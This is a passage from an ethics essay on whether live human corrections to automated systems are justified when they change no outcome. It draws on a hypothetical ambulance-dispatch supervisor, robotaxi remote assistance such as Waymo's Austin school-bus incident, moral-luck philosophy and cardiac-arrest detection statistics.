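Premise 2 covers one intervention at a time, but a busy dispatch centre makes thousands. The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed why that matters with a story about bandits, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later they have qualms about doing it again, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans, so every bandit takes one bean from each plate instead. The villagers again lose all their food, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice.

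*Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes Glover's answer, the Principle of Divisibility. When many small acts add up to a definite harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, however small its effect on any one person. Each of the hundred bandits has taken a hundred beans, so each is responsible for the loss of a whole lunch. On this view premise 2 is false of the bandits, because each of them leaves people slightly worse off.

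Parfit (1984), in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that turns up the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The victims end up in agony. Parfit gives two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly:

- Pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, so each press does a great deal of harm when added up over a thousand people.
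- The torturers together cause the agony, and an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

The first explanation, like Glover's, contradicts premise 2. The second contradicts premise 1 instead. Parfit thinks the second is less controversial but prefers the first because of a further case, in which only one torturer turns up one morning and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once. Parfit believes that this is wrong too, even though the torturer is not part of a group.

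Emergency dispatch is a simple example of the same problem. Suppose that each live correction delays the software by a fiftieth of a second while a hundred callers are waiting. No caller could detect the delay, but it adds up to two seconds of waiting across all of them, so a supervisor who says that her correction takes nothing from anyone is wrong. If the centre makes 5,000 such corrections a day, its callers lose nearly three hours between them.

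Small chances add up as well. Parfit points out that an engineer could sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million risk to one person, but not a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe in each of the many components of many nuclear reactors. Suppose that one correction in 50,000 sets off a fatal software error. Each supervisor can be almost certain that her correction will not, but at 5,000 corrections a day the city should expect a death every ten days. The total can also favour correcting. If one correction in 20,000 prevented a death, the practice would save someone every four days and be well worth doing, though a supervisor could not detect either rate from a single call.

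Kagan (2011) describes a harder puzzle for consequentialists, in which enough people acting together produce a bad result, although no one person's act seems to make a difference. In one of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Similarly, two supervisors who are not listening properly might both change a patient's label to "sprained ankle", when either entry would have been enough to send his ambulance elsewhere. Given the other entry, neither changed the outcome, but the patient has no ambulance, and it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

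Part of the problem is that both premises rest on a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. *What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes this comparative account of harm from a causal one, on which an event harms someone by causing a bad condition. The causal account makes it easier to hold each supervisor responsible for the missing ambulance. It also shows that "changes nothing" is ambiguous, because an intervention can be one of the causes of an outcome that would have happened anyway.

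### The intervener who never steps in

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Its central thought experiment relies on the difference between causing an outcome and making it inevitable. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits while Jones makes up his mind. If a twitch in Jones's face shows that he is about to choose something else, Black will force the choice with a threat, a potion, or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wanted, and Black does nothing.

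Jones could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is still as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there, because Black played no part in what led him to act.

Philosophers have argued about this ever since. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the reply that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom", since he could at least have produced the sign that would have made Black step in. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* maintains that such stories should not change the mind of anyone who already believes the principle. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) allows that Frankfurt may have separated responsibility from control, but not that this reconciles responsibility with determinism. These objections do not undermine the more modest point that is useful in the supervisor's case, which is that an unused power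 can guarantee a result without helping to explain it.

Suppose the supervisor has decided to send the fastest ambulance herself if the system picks a different one. The system picks the fastest. The man would have got that ambulance whatever the system did, but the system sent it by applying its rule to its reading. Anyone assessing the system should count this as a correct dispatch based on a wrong reading, just as they would if the supervisor had been absent.

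Whether the supervisor was right to hold back is a separate question, and Frankfurt's case offers little help with it because his conclusion is about Jones rather than Black. Black never had to act, but he is hardly innocent, since he was prepared to drug a man to get his way. The supervisor's readiness is to her credit because she was prepared to get a patient the right ambulance. If the system had chosen badly and she had done nothing, she could not have excused herself by saying that her unused power explained nothing, because she could have prevented the harm and it was her job to do so. When intervening would not change the outcome, her inaction allows only a wrong word on a screen.

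The comparison with machines fails in more than one way. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a machine could play Black's part, but his Jones is a human being, who acts for reasons and can answer for them. If the dispatch software plays Jones's part, the responsibility that Frankfurt leaves with Jones must go to people instead, such as those who built, bought or agreed to oversee the software. The supervisor may be one of them.

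Black is also an outsider whose absence would have changed nothing. By contrast, a city might let software dispatch ambulances only because someone supervises it, and without that supervisor the system would never have taken the call. Finally, Black reads Jones perfectly and always acts in time, whereas Cruise's remote staff had no chance to act before their car moved off.

### Whom a correction could wrong

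If a correction is wrong although it harms no one, it should be possible to say whom it wrongs. An honest correction gives the patient little to complain about, because it describes him more accurately than the software did and gets him the same help. But he could reasonably reject a rule that let staff deliberately enter false labels whenever they expected it not to matter, since his life might depend on whether they were right. On Healey's account, a supervisor who typed "stroke" to amuse a colleague would wrong the patient even if the label had no effect.

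An intervention that changes nothing may also wrong the person who answers for the system. Suppose a medical director certifies the software's readings to the city each year. She has no complaint about a live correction if she has allowed them, but if she has forbidden them, a supervisor who makes one leaves her vouching for readings that the software did not produce. Her claim resembles the householder's but is weaker, because a householder can keep people out of a bedroom for no reason, while the director holds her authority for the benefit of callers and needs a reason connected with them to forbid corrections.

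A hospital doctor, a coroner or a developer who took no part in the call may have the most serious complaint. They may later need to know what happened, and they have only the record to rely on.

### A log that gives the wrong reason

The supervisor's edit might fall into the following sequence.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The system labels the call "fall, unconscious" |
| 20:14:06 | Its rule sends the fastest ambulance |
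| 20:14:40 | The supervisor changes the label to "cardiac arrest" |

If the new label overwrites the old one, the log will read "cardiac arrest; fastest ambulance sent 20:14:06". Both statements are true, since the man's heart had stopped and the ambulance left at that time. But a reader will naturally make the false inference that the system sent the ambulance because it recognised a cardiac arrest.

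In another, similar example from Frankfurt, Jones has already decided to do something when a stranger threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones acts because of his original decision, though the threat would have been enough to move him. A witness who reported only that someone had threatened Jones and that he had then acted would be right about both events but wrong about why he acted. The overwritten log is worse, because the supervisor's label came 34 seconds after the dispatch and could not have influenced it.

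If she had made the edit before the ambulance left, the error would be different. The system would have acted on "cardiac arrest", so the log would show the right reason for the dispatch but omit that a person had supplied the reading. The outcome and the finished log are the same in both versions, but an investigator would need to know which had happened.

In a hypothetical year, the system takes calls about 1,000 cardiac arrests and recognises 700. Supervisors correct another 200 during the calls, and 100 stay wrong. If corrections overwrite the original labels, the log shows a recognition rate of 90% instead of 70%. The city decides that 90% is good enough and moves its supervisors to other work. The next year, 300 arrests carry the wrong label instead of 100, and some of those patients have no nurse next door to help them.

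Each of the 200 corrections may have left its patient's outcome unchanged. No single correction misled the city either, because the city would have made the same decision at 89.9%. Together, though, the corrections did mislead it, just as the bandits together emptied the plates. The neutrality argument is least persuasive here because it excuses each correction individually, even though together they removed a safeguard.

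The supervisor's share of the blame for this depends on what she knows. If nobody told her that the software discards the old label, she entered a correct one in good faith, and the blame belongs to whoever designed the form, because a single box cannot record both what happened to the man and how the system classified it. Leaving "fall" in the box would preserve the system's classification for the developer but misinform the hospital about what happened to the man.

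If she does know, she is misleading people who can legitimately expect a log to show what the system did. On the contractualist view, she wrongs them even if nobody opens the file. A consequentialist would say that an unread log harms no one and that her fault lies in the chance that somebody will read it. Her case is still far from that of Cruise, which admitted to filing a false report to influence an investigation, because she does not want to deceive anybody. Her good intentions reduce the blame, but the log is still inaccurate.

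The objection no longer applies if the software adds her label beside the old one, with her name and the time. If a supervisor has the authority to correct labels, has listened properly, and uses software that keeps both entries, none of the objections so far is a reason to call a correction wrong when it leaves the outcome unchanged.

### Two careless flags

Carelessness complicates that verdict. Imagine two supervisors on different nights, each only half listening, who change a correct label from "cardiac arrest" to "fall". On the first night, the change has no effect. On the second, another emergency comes in a minute later, and the system diverts the ambulance to it because the first call is now labelled a fall. The patient in cardiac arrest dies, though the second supervisor was no more careless than the first.

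Nagel (1979) calls it moral luck when people judge someone morally for something that depended partly on factors outside that person's control. His example is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If the driver hits and kills a child who runs into the road, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over where children run. Nagel thinks that people cannot easily give up the belief that blame should depend on what a person controls, or the conflicting belief that the driver who kills a child has done something worse.

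He also observes that, in cases of negligence, blame seems to correspond to the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. Taken literally, that would clear the first supervisor, because multiplying any fault by a result of zero gives zero blame. But Nagel's lucky driver still deserves some blame for neglecting his brakes. The formula therefore needs a minimum level of blame that doesn't depend on the result, and the neutrality argument doesn't allow one.

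Enoch and Marmor (2007) argue in *The case against moral luck* that luck makes no moral difference, even though reckless driving that kills seems morally different from reckless driving that doesn't. If they are right, the two supervisors are equally to blame. Philosophers on both sides can therefore agree that the first supervisor did something wrong, although they disagree about whether the second did something worse.

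A supervisor who changes a label during an emergency call may not know until the call is over whether she has affected the outcome, because that can depend on luck, such as whether a stranger who has not yet dialled does so. Nagel describes a parent in a similar position, who has left a baby in a running bath and realises on the way upstairs that he will turn out to have been merely careless or to have done something awful. Since the supervisor can't know in advance that her intervention will be neutral, she has to decide whether to make it by how likely it is to do harm.

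Bernard Williams, who with Thomas Nagel began the modern debate on moral luck, wrote about people who do harm without being at fault. A lorry driver who kills a child despite driving carefully will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander cannot share because the bystander didn't do it. A supervisor might listen closely, make a sound correction, and set off a software fault that leaves someone without an ambulance. She has nothing to apologise for in how she did her job, but it would be odd if she felt no different from a colleague at the next desk.

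Williams went further, using the example of a character based loosely on the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he will succeed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams used him to argue that even the rational justification of a choice is partly a matter of luck. A supervisor who breaks protocol on a hunch takes a similar risk. Her colleagues will probably praise her judgement if a second crew arrives and saves the man, but they will call her reckless if the new label sends the crew to the wrong address, even though she had the same evidence in both cases.

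Managers who review only the flags that do harm will be relying on luck too. If one in 500 careless flags leaves a patient without an ambulance, they will investigate that one and miss the other 499, including those raised by supervisors who are still not paying full attention.

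## Correcting a system's reading of an event while it runs

Even if the supervisor does nothing wrong by correcting "fall" to "cardiac arrest", she may have no reason to do it while the ambulance is on the road. She could make the same correction an hour later, when no patient depends on her attention.

### The case for correcting now

The argument for making the correction during the call has four premises:

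1. The supervisor knows something about the event that the system has missed.
2. The system may make more decisions before the event is over, and some of them may depend on its reading.
3. She can correct the reading at little cost and little risk.
4. Someone who can prevent harm to others at little cost should do so.

The fourth premise is the least controversial. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer defended a demanding version of it with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by ought to pull out even if it means muddying their clothes. Hardly anyone disputes the example, and changing a label is an even smaller sacrifice. But the principle applies to the supervisor only if her correction might prevent some harm, and the man in the kitchen, unlike the child, is already getting all the help there is.

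The first premise can be true in two ways. She may have evidence that never reached the system, such as a second call from a neighbour, or she may have understood the same sounds better, for example by recognising that someone is counting chest compressions. Having her own evidence gives her a clear advantage. If she has only the same recording, she needs some reason to trust her judgement over the software's.

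The second premise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the correction is outcome-neutral. If no later decision depends on the label, correcting it prevents no harm, and the argument fails. The argument works only if she is unsure whether the correction is neutral. Correcting the label is then a precaution that makes no difference on most nights, but if a second emergency comes in, the right label may stop the system from diverting this ambulance.

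She should correct the label now if *pG* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that a later decision in this event depends on the label, *G* is the average gain to the patient when one does (allowing for the chance that she is wrong), and *c* is the expected loss from correcting now, mostly because it takes her attention. On the 100-point scale used earlier, suppose that the label matters later in one call in fifty and that the right one is then worth 40 points. The expected gain is 0.8 points. If the few seconds of typing carry a 1% chance that she misses something worth 50 points, the expected loss is 0.5 points, and she should make the correction. If the label matters in only one call in a hundred, the expected gain falls to 0.4 points and she should leave the label as it is. If the correction really is neutral, no later decision depends on the label, so *p* is zero and she should not make the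 correction if it carries any expected loss.

### The argument from delay

This calculation deliberately leaves out the benefits people usually mention first, an accurate record and better training data, because they are the same whether she corrects the label at 20:14 or at 21:00. This is the argument from delay. If a benefit lies only in the record or in later training, people can secure it after the event at no risk to anyone in it, so it gives them no reason to intervene during the event.

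The argument depends on what counts as "after". If the ambulance crew passes the label on to the hospital, the event continues after they reach the kitchen, until nobody treating this patient will act on the reading. The supervisor handles dozens of calls in a shift and may also forget to make a correction she has postponed. She can avoid that by typing a note into a field that the system does not read.

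A more serious objection is that learning after the event can be slow, which leaves other people exposed to the fault in the meantime. In the autumn of 2025, for example, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped for children. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that the company had updated its software by 17 November and met the school district in December to review data on the buses' light patterns. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more violations after the update. A year later, on 9 November 2026, federal regulators opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents had come after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.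 Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The delay here was harmful, or at least dangerous, but a live correction would not have shortened it. Correcting one car's reading of one bus would not have changed the software in any other car. An hour's wait before reporting a fault is trivial next to months of engineering. The case for waiting therefore holds, except when the reading may affect a later decision within the same event.

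### How remote assistance works

Robotaxi companies already pay people to supply or correct a car's reading in real time. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company insists that these agents do not drive its cars or continuously monitor them. The companies gave more detail in letters to Senator Edward Markey early in 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter in the same collection describes an exchange that usually takes seconds:

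1. The car's software classes a situation as ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. A matching system gives the request to a free agent with a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software uses the answer or rejects it, and the agent returns to the pool to wait for another car.

The agents' powers vary from company to company, as the letters show.

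| Company | What a remote agent can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and, on request, assess a scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, though it had done so only in training |
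| Tesla | Advise, change the route, nudge the car a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

Some of these exchanges do not change the outcome. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies, so those replies come too late to have an effect. When a car detects a collision, agents are alerted to confirm it, but Waymo has designed the car to pull over whether they confirm it or not. An agent's answer therefore can neither cause nor prevent the pullover, even if someone is trapped under the car, as the woman was under the Cruise car.

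Agents can do more once a car has stopped. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica and stopped almost immediately. The child had minor injuries. Federal crash investigators at the NTSB found that an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Half of them work in the Philippines, and no other company in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry uses agents abroad. All seven companies refused to tell his office how often their agents intervene, and Waymo called such figures trade secrets in its letter. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can work out how often a person's reading of a scene determines what a car does.

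The companies also differ in how long a message takes to travel between car and agent, with averages from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. No federal standard limits this delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in a press release about the findings that the senator was preparing a bill to regulate the delay, the agents' location and qualifications, and company reporting.

### The school bus in Austin

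At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has no central divider, and the morning was clear and dry. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, gives the sequence of events.

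An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance team a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles broke Texas law by passing the bus, and none of them crashed.

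Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain why the agent answered "No". The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds, which is hardly long enough for the picture to have missed a bus that stood there while four cars went past. The answer remains unexplained.

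The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

It is not certain that the agent's wrong answer caused the car to drive on. According to The Straits Times, the defect that Waymo tried to repair in late 2025 could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. This car may have been about to move whatever the agent said, in which case the answer did not change the outcome. But the car waited, received a "No" and then drove on, so it is more likely that the answer caused it to move.

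### Advice and control

Waymo's agent did not steer the car or press the accelerator, but a better test of control is whether changing only the agent's answer would have changed what the car did. If "Yes" would have kept the car still and "No" sent it past the bus, the agent chose between those two actions, even though the software carried them out.

Waymo's main defence is that its software can reject an agent's advice. Its letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. That veto worked because the car's sensors detected the cyclist independently of the agent. In Austin, the software's reason for staying put was the same reading it had asked the agent about. Software that requests an answer because its own evidence is inconclusive has little basis for rejecting that answer. The veto may therefore prevent collisions, as the companies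 claim, but do much less to stop a car from acting on a mistaken description of the scene.

Information can also go out of date before a car finishes acting on it. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The officer's signal may have been right for the road conditions a few seconds earlier.

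A person who advises a system on its reading of an event has no control over its action only if every answer they might give leads to the same action. Waymo's collision alerts meet that condition for the decision to pull over. But such advice is also worthless for that decision, by Howard's measure of the value of information. A company therefore cannot truthfully claim both that its agents' answers help a car decide and that the agents have no control over what it decides.

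The Austin car was already correctly stopped when it sent its question, so a correct answer would have kept it there, while a wrong one could send it past children boarding a bus. Likewise, the right ambulance is already on its way, so a new label from the supervisor can only leave that decision unchanged or make it worse. The label can help the patient only through later decisions. An answer might have helped later in Austin too, since a "Yes" could have stopped the software from wrongly answering the question itself a few seconds afterward.

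### Putting human judgement into the design

Santoro, a professor of management, argues against relying on such corrections in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, because late intervention in a crisis is often too slow, too inconsistent and too prone to the biases that the system was meant to reduce. Santoro would have people make the important judgements when they design a system and then monitor its overall results.

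Santoro develops the argument most fully in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. In his example, soldiers have a report that links a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers consider how this one is moving, the time and what is nearby. Santoro disputes the view, which many people would hold, that only someone on the spot can make such a judgement. If the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can in principle build them into the model. If the situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

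He adds that any system must balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing innocent people. That balance is a matter of policy and should not vary with who is on duty. The operators' job in real time is to notice when the system as a whole is drifting or failing, and to step in then.

The argument fits the cases here rather well. A voice counting compressions is a regular cue, and developers could train the dispatch software to recognise it. A school bus's flashing red lights and extended stop arm are highly standardised cues. Waymo could also have programmed its cars to wait beside any stopped school bus until the signals were clearly off, whatever an agent said. Cars would sometimes have waited for no reason, but the agent's "No" from Novi would have done no harm.

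However, the system running during an emergency may lack a cue that engineers could have built into it. Waymo's engineers had been working on the school bus problem for months, and Koopman counts two failed fixes. The other half of the dilemma is also questionable, because Santoro describes an operator who has no more information than the system. A supervisor who has just spoken to the neighbour across the landing knows something that engineers could not have built into the software beforehand.

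*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still act before the system's output takes effect. It also warns that operators need enough time and a suitable interface, and that people tend to defer to machines. In one study it cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

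His argument is convincing against a city that installs weak dispatch software and counts on supervisors to catch its mistakes, but it does not show that a supervisor with better information should keep it to herself. If she makes the same correction every night, however, the developers need to repair the fault rather than rely on her to correct it.

### Authority to correct

A person can know better than a system and still lack the standing to correct it. On the weekend before 4 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, rather than a remote agent, got in and drove the car out of the way. The officer had no role at Waymo, but the need to get the ambulance through justified the intervention. Someone whose correction will change nothing lacks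 that justification, so their standing has to come from their job or from a request for help.

A request for help gives the person asked only limited standing to intervene. The agent in Novi could answer the question about the bus, but being asked gave the agent no general authority over the car. The Austin school district had even less standing. Its bus cameras had recorded the violations and it was responsible for the children, so in November 2025 it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but Waymo refused.

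Data-protection law deals with the opposite problem, in which a person takes part in the process but cannot change the result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that European regulators endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by adding a person as a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

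The EDPS, which offers no legal interpretation, similarly distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves a system's decisions, from a "symbolic gesture". One of its examples is the algorithm that the British exams regulator Ofqual used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

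By these standards, a city's dispatch system would not count as supervised by humans just because staff could edit its labels. If staff had no way to redirect an ambulance, and their edits never redirected one, they would only be keeping records. The supervisor in the emergency call meets the standards because she can also override the system, whether or not she does so.

The Austin agent is a harder case because one word from the agent was probably enough to send the car past the bus, even though Waymo says the agent had no authority over its movements. A test based only on formal authority would not count that influence. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice considered practical influence instead. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan.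 By the same reasoning, a dispatch label would be more than a description whenever the choice of ambulance depends heavily on it.

### Where the blame falls

People in the agent's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

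Two days after the NTSB released its preliminary report, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not determined this, and the article notes that the investigation was continuing. The headline blames only the agent, not the engineers who designed a car that would probably move on the basis of one answer, or the managers who kept the cars running during school hours after the November update had failed to stop the violations.

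The agent may still deserve some of the blame. If the screen plainly showed flashing lights and a stop arm, "No" was a bad mistake. But the agent was also working under rules that someone else wrote. According to Waymo's letter, the company measures agents on accuracy and speed, and a mistake brings "instant decertification" until the agent has retrained. An agent who is unsure about a bus therefore has to choose between answering quickly and taking longer to be sure, and is held personally responsible if that choice is wrong.

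Santoro suggests a fairer way to share the blame. The armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI systems. An engineer who ignored a known fault would deserve more blame than one who followed sound procedures, however far either was from the event. In Austin, investigators would have to ask both what the agent could see and what Waymo's managers knew about the fault after about two dozen violations.

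The prospect of blame also discourages live corrections. If the supervisor leaves "fall" on the screen, the mistake remains the software's. Once she changes it to "cardiac arrest", the log shows her name beside the reading, and investigators will come to her first if a later decision goes badly. She therefore has a selfish reason to wait, even when the chance of helping the patient justifies a correction. A city that wants her to make corrections should record what she could see and hear at the time, and promise in advance not to punish a careful correction that turns out badly.

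## Wrong flags and the harm they do

A supervisor who corrects a label can listen carefully, feel sure of what she heard and still be wrong. How often this happens depends partly on her skill and, more than most people expect, on how rare the sound she is listening for is.

### False alarms and misses

A *false alarm* is a flag that reports something that has not happened. A *miss* is a failure to flag something that has. The remote agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin made a miss, because the bus did have its signals on. Three measures describe how often a person or a machine makes these errors:

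- *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that get a flag.
- *Specificity* is the share of all other cases that correctly get no flag.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are right.

Someone who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on both how common the emergency is and how good the flagger is.

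From September 2018 to December 2019, software analysed 169,049 emergency calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service for signs of cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that 1,110 of the calls (0.7%) concerned an arrest, and that the software had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. Those figures imply roughly the following numbers of calls.

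| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 940 | 170 | 1,110 |
| No cardiac arrest | 4,370 | 163,570 | 167,940 |

The software classified 97% of the calls correctly, yet fewer than one alert in five was right (17.8%). It raised false alarms on only 2.6% of the calls without an arrest, but there were about 151 of those calls for every arrest. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

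where prevalence is the share of calls that concern the emergency.

The alerts were still informative. Each one raised the chance of an arrest from under 1% to nearly 18%, which is a good reason to ask the caller another question but not enough to assume an arrest.

When an emergency is rare, improving specificity helps more than improving sensitivity. If the Copenhagen software had caught every arrest with the same rate of false alarms, the share of its alerts that were right would have risen only to 20%. If it had caught no more arrests but reached a specificity of 99.9%, about 85% of its alerts would have been right. The dispatchers missed more arrests than the software, with a sensitivity of 77.5%, but their specificity was 99.6%, and they were right 55.8% of the time when they identified an arrest.

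The same arithmetic applies to a supervisor who checks labels. Suppose the dispatch system labels 10,000 calls and gets 200 wrong. She notices 90% of the wrong labels and mistakenly disputes only 3% of the right ones. She then corrects 180 errors and introduces 294, so the number of wrong labels rises from 200 to 314. To correct more labels than she spoils, she would have to dispute fewer than 1.8% of the right ones, and that limit falls as the system becomes more accurate.

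### The break-even rule

Counting errors is not enough, because a wrong flag may do much less harm than a right one does good, or much more. Suppose that a right flag gains the patient *B* compared with waiting, that a wrong one does harm *H*, and that raising either costs *c* in attention. If *p* is the chance that the supervisor is right, the flag is worth, on average,

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c*

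This is more than zero only when

*p* > (*H* + *c*) / (*B* + *H*)

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a similar threshold in 1975 for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In the simpler rule *pG* > *c*, *p* was the chance that a later decision would depend on the label. Here *p* has a different meaning, and that chance is part of *B* and *H*.

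In the earlier example, the second crew adds 10 points if the patient is in cardiac arrest and loses 4 if he has only fainted. If the attention a flag takes up is worth half a point, the threshold for flagging is (4 + 0.5) / (10 + 4), or 32%. A supervisor who thinks there is a 40% chance of an arrest should flag it, although she is more likely to be wrong than right. A supervisor whose only evidence is a Copenhagen alert, which has an 18% chance of being right, should not flag it.

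In the original emergency call, the fastest ambulance is already on its way and the patient needs nothing else, so *B* = 0. The benefits to the record don't count towards *B* because, by the argument from delay, the supervisor can secure them afterwards. With *H* and *c* as before, the threshold is 4.5 / 4, or 112.5%. No one can be more than 100% sure, so no degree of confidence justifies the flag. If flagging took none of her attention, the threshold would still be 100%, and flagging would have no net benefit even if she were certain.

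The threshold climbs steeply as the benefit shrinks.

| Benefit of a right flag (*B*) | Confidence needed (*H* = 4, *c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 19% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0 | 112.5% |

Certainty stops being enough as soon as the benefit falls to the cost of attention, which happens before it reaches zero.

A supervisor can seldom be sure that *B* is exactly zero. On the earlier figures, the label matters later in one call in fifty, and in those calls a correct label gains 40 points. If a wrong label loses 40 points, *B* and *H* are both 0.8. If the attention a flag takes is counted as before, she needs to be more than 81% sure she is right. Hearing a neighbour count compressions aloud might make her that sure, but a vague sense that the caller sounds too frightened for a fall would not.

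The rule also assumes that she knows *p*. People and machines are *calibrated* if the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A supervisor who feels 95% sure but is right 80% of the time will flag too often, and she won't discover this unless somebody checks her flags against what the ambulance crews found.

### The Copenhagen trial

Alerts that are wrong four times in five might still help dispatchers who know how to use them. To test this, Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls that the software had flagged as possible cardiac arrests. In about half, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the rest, the software recorded the alert but hid it. The trial therefore hid correct alerts from dispatchers who were about to miss an arrest, which raises a separate ethical question.

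The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. They could ignore an alert, but if they followed it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once. The researchers then excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which CPR had begun before the call, and compared what happened in the remaining 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
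| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

Chance alone could easily have produced differences this small (*P* = .15 for recognition). The software detected the arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did, but showing dispatchers the alerts did not speed them up.

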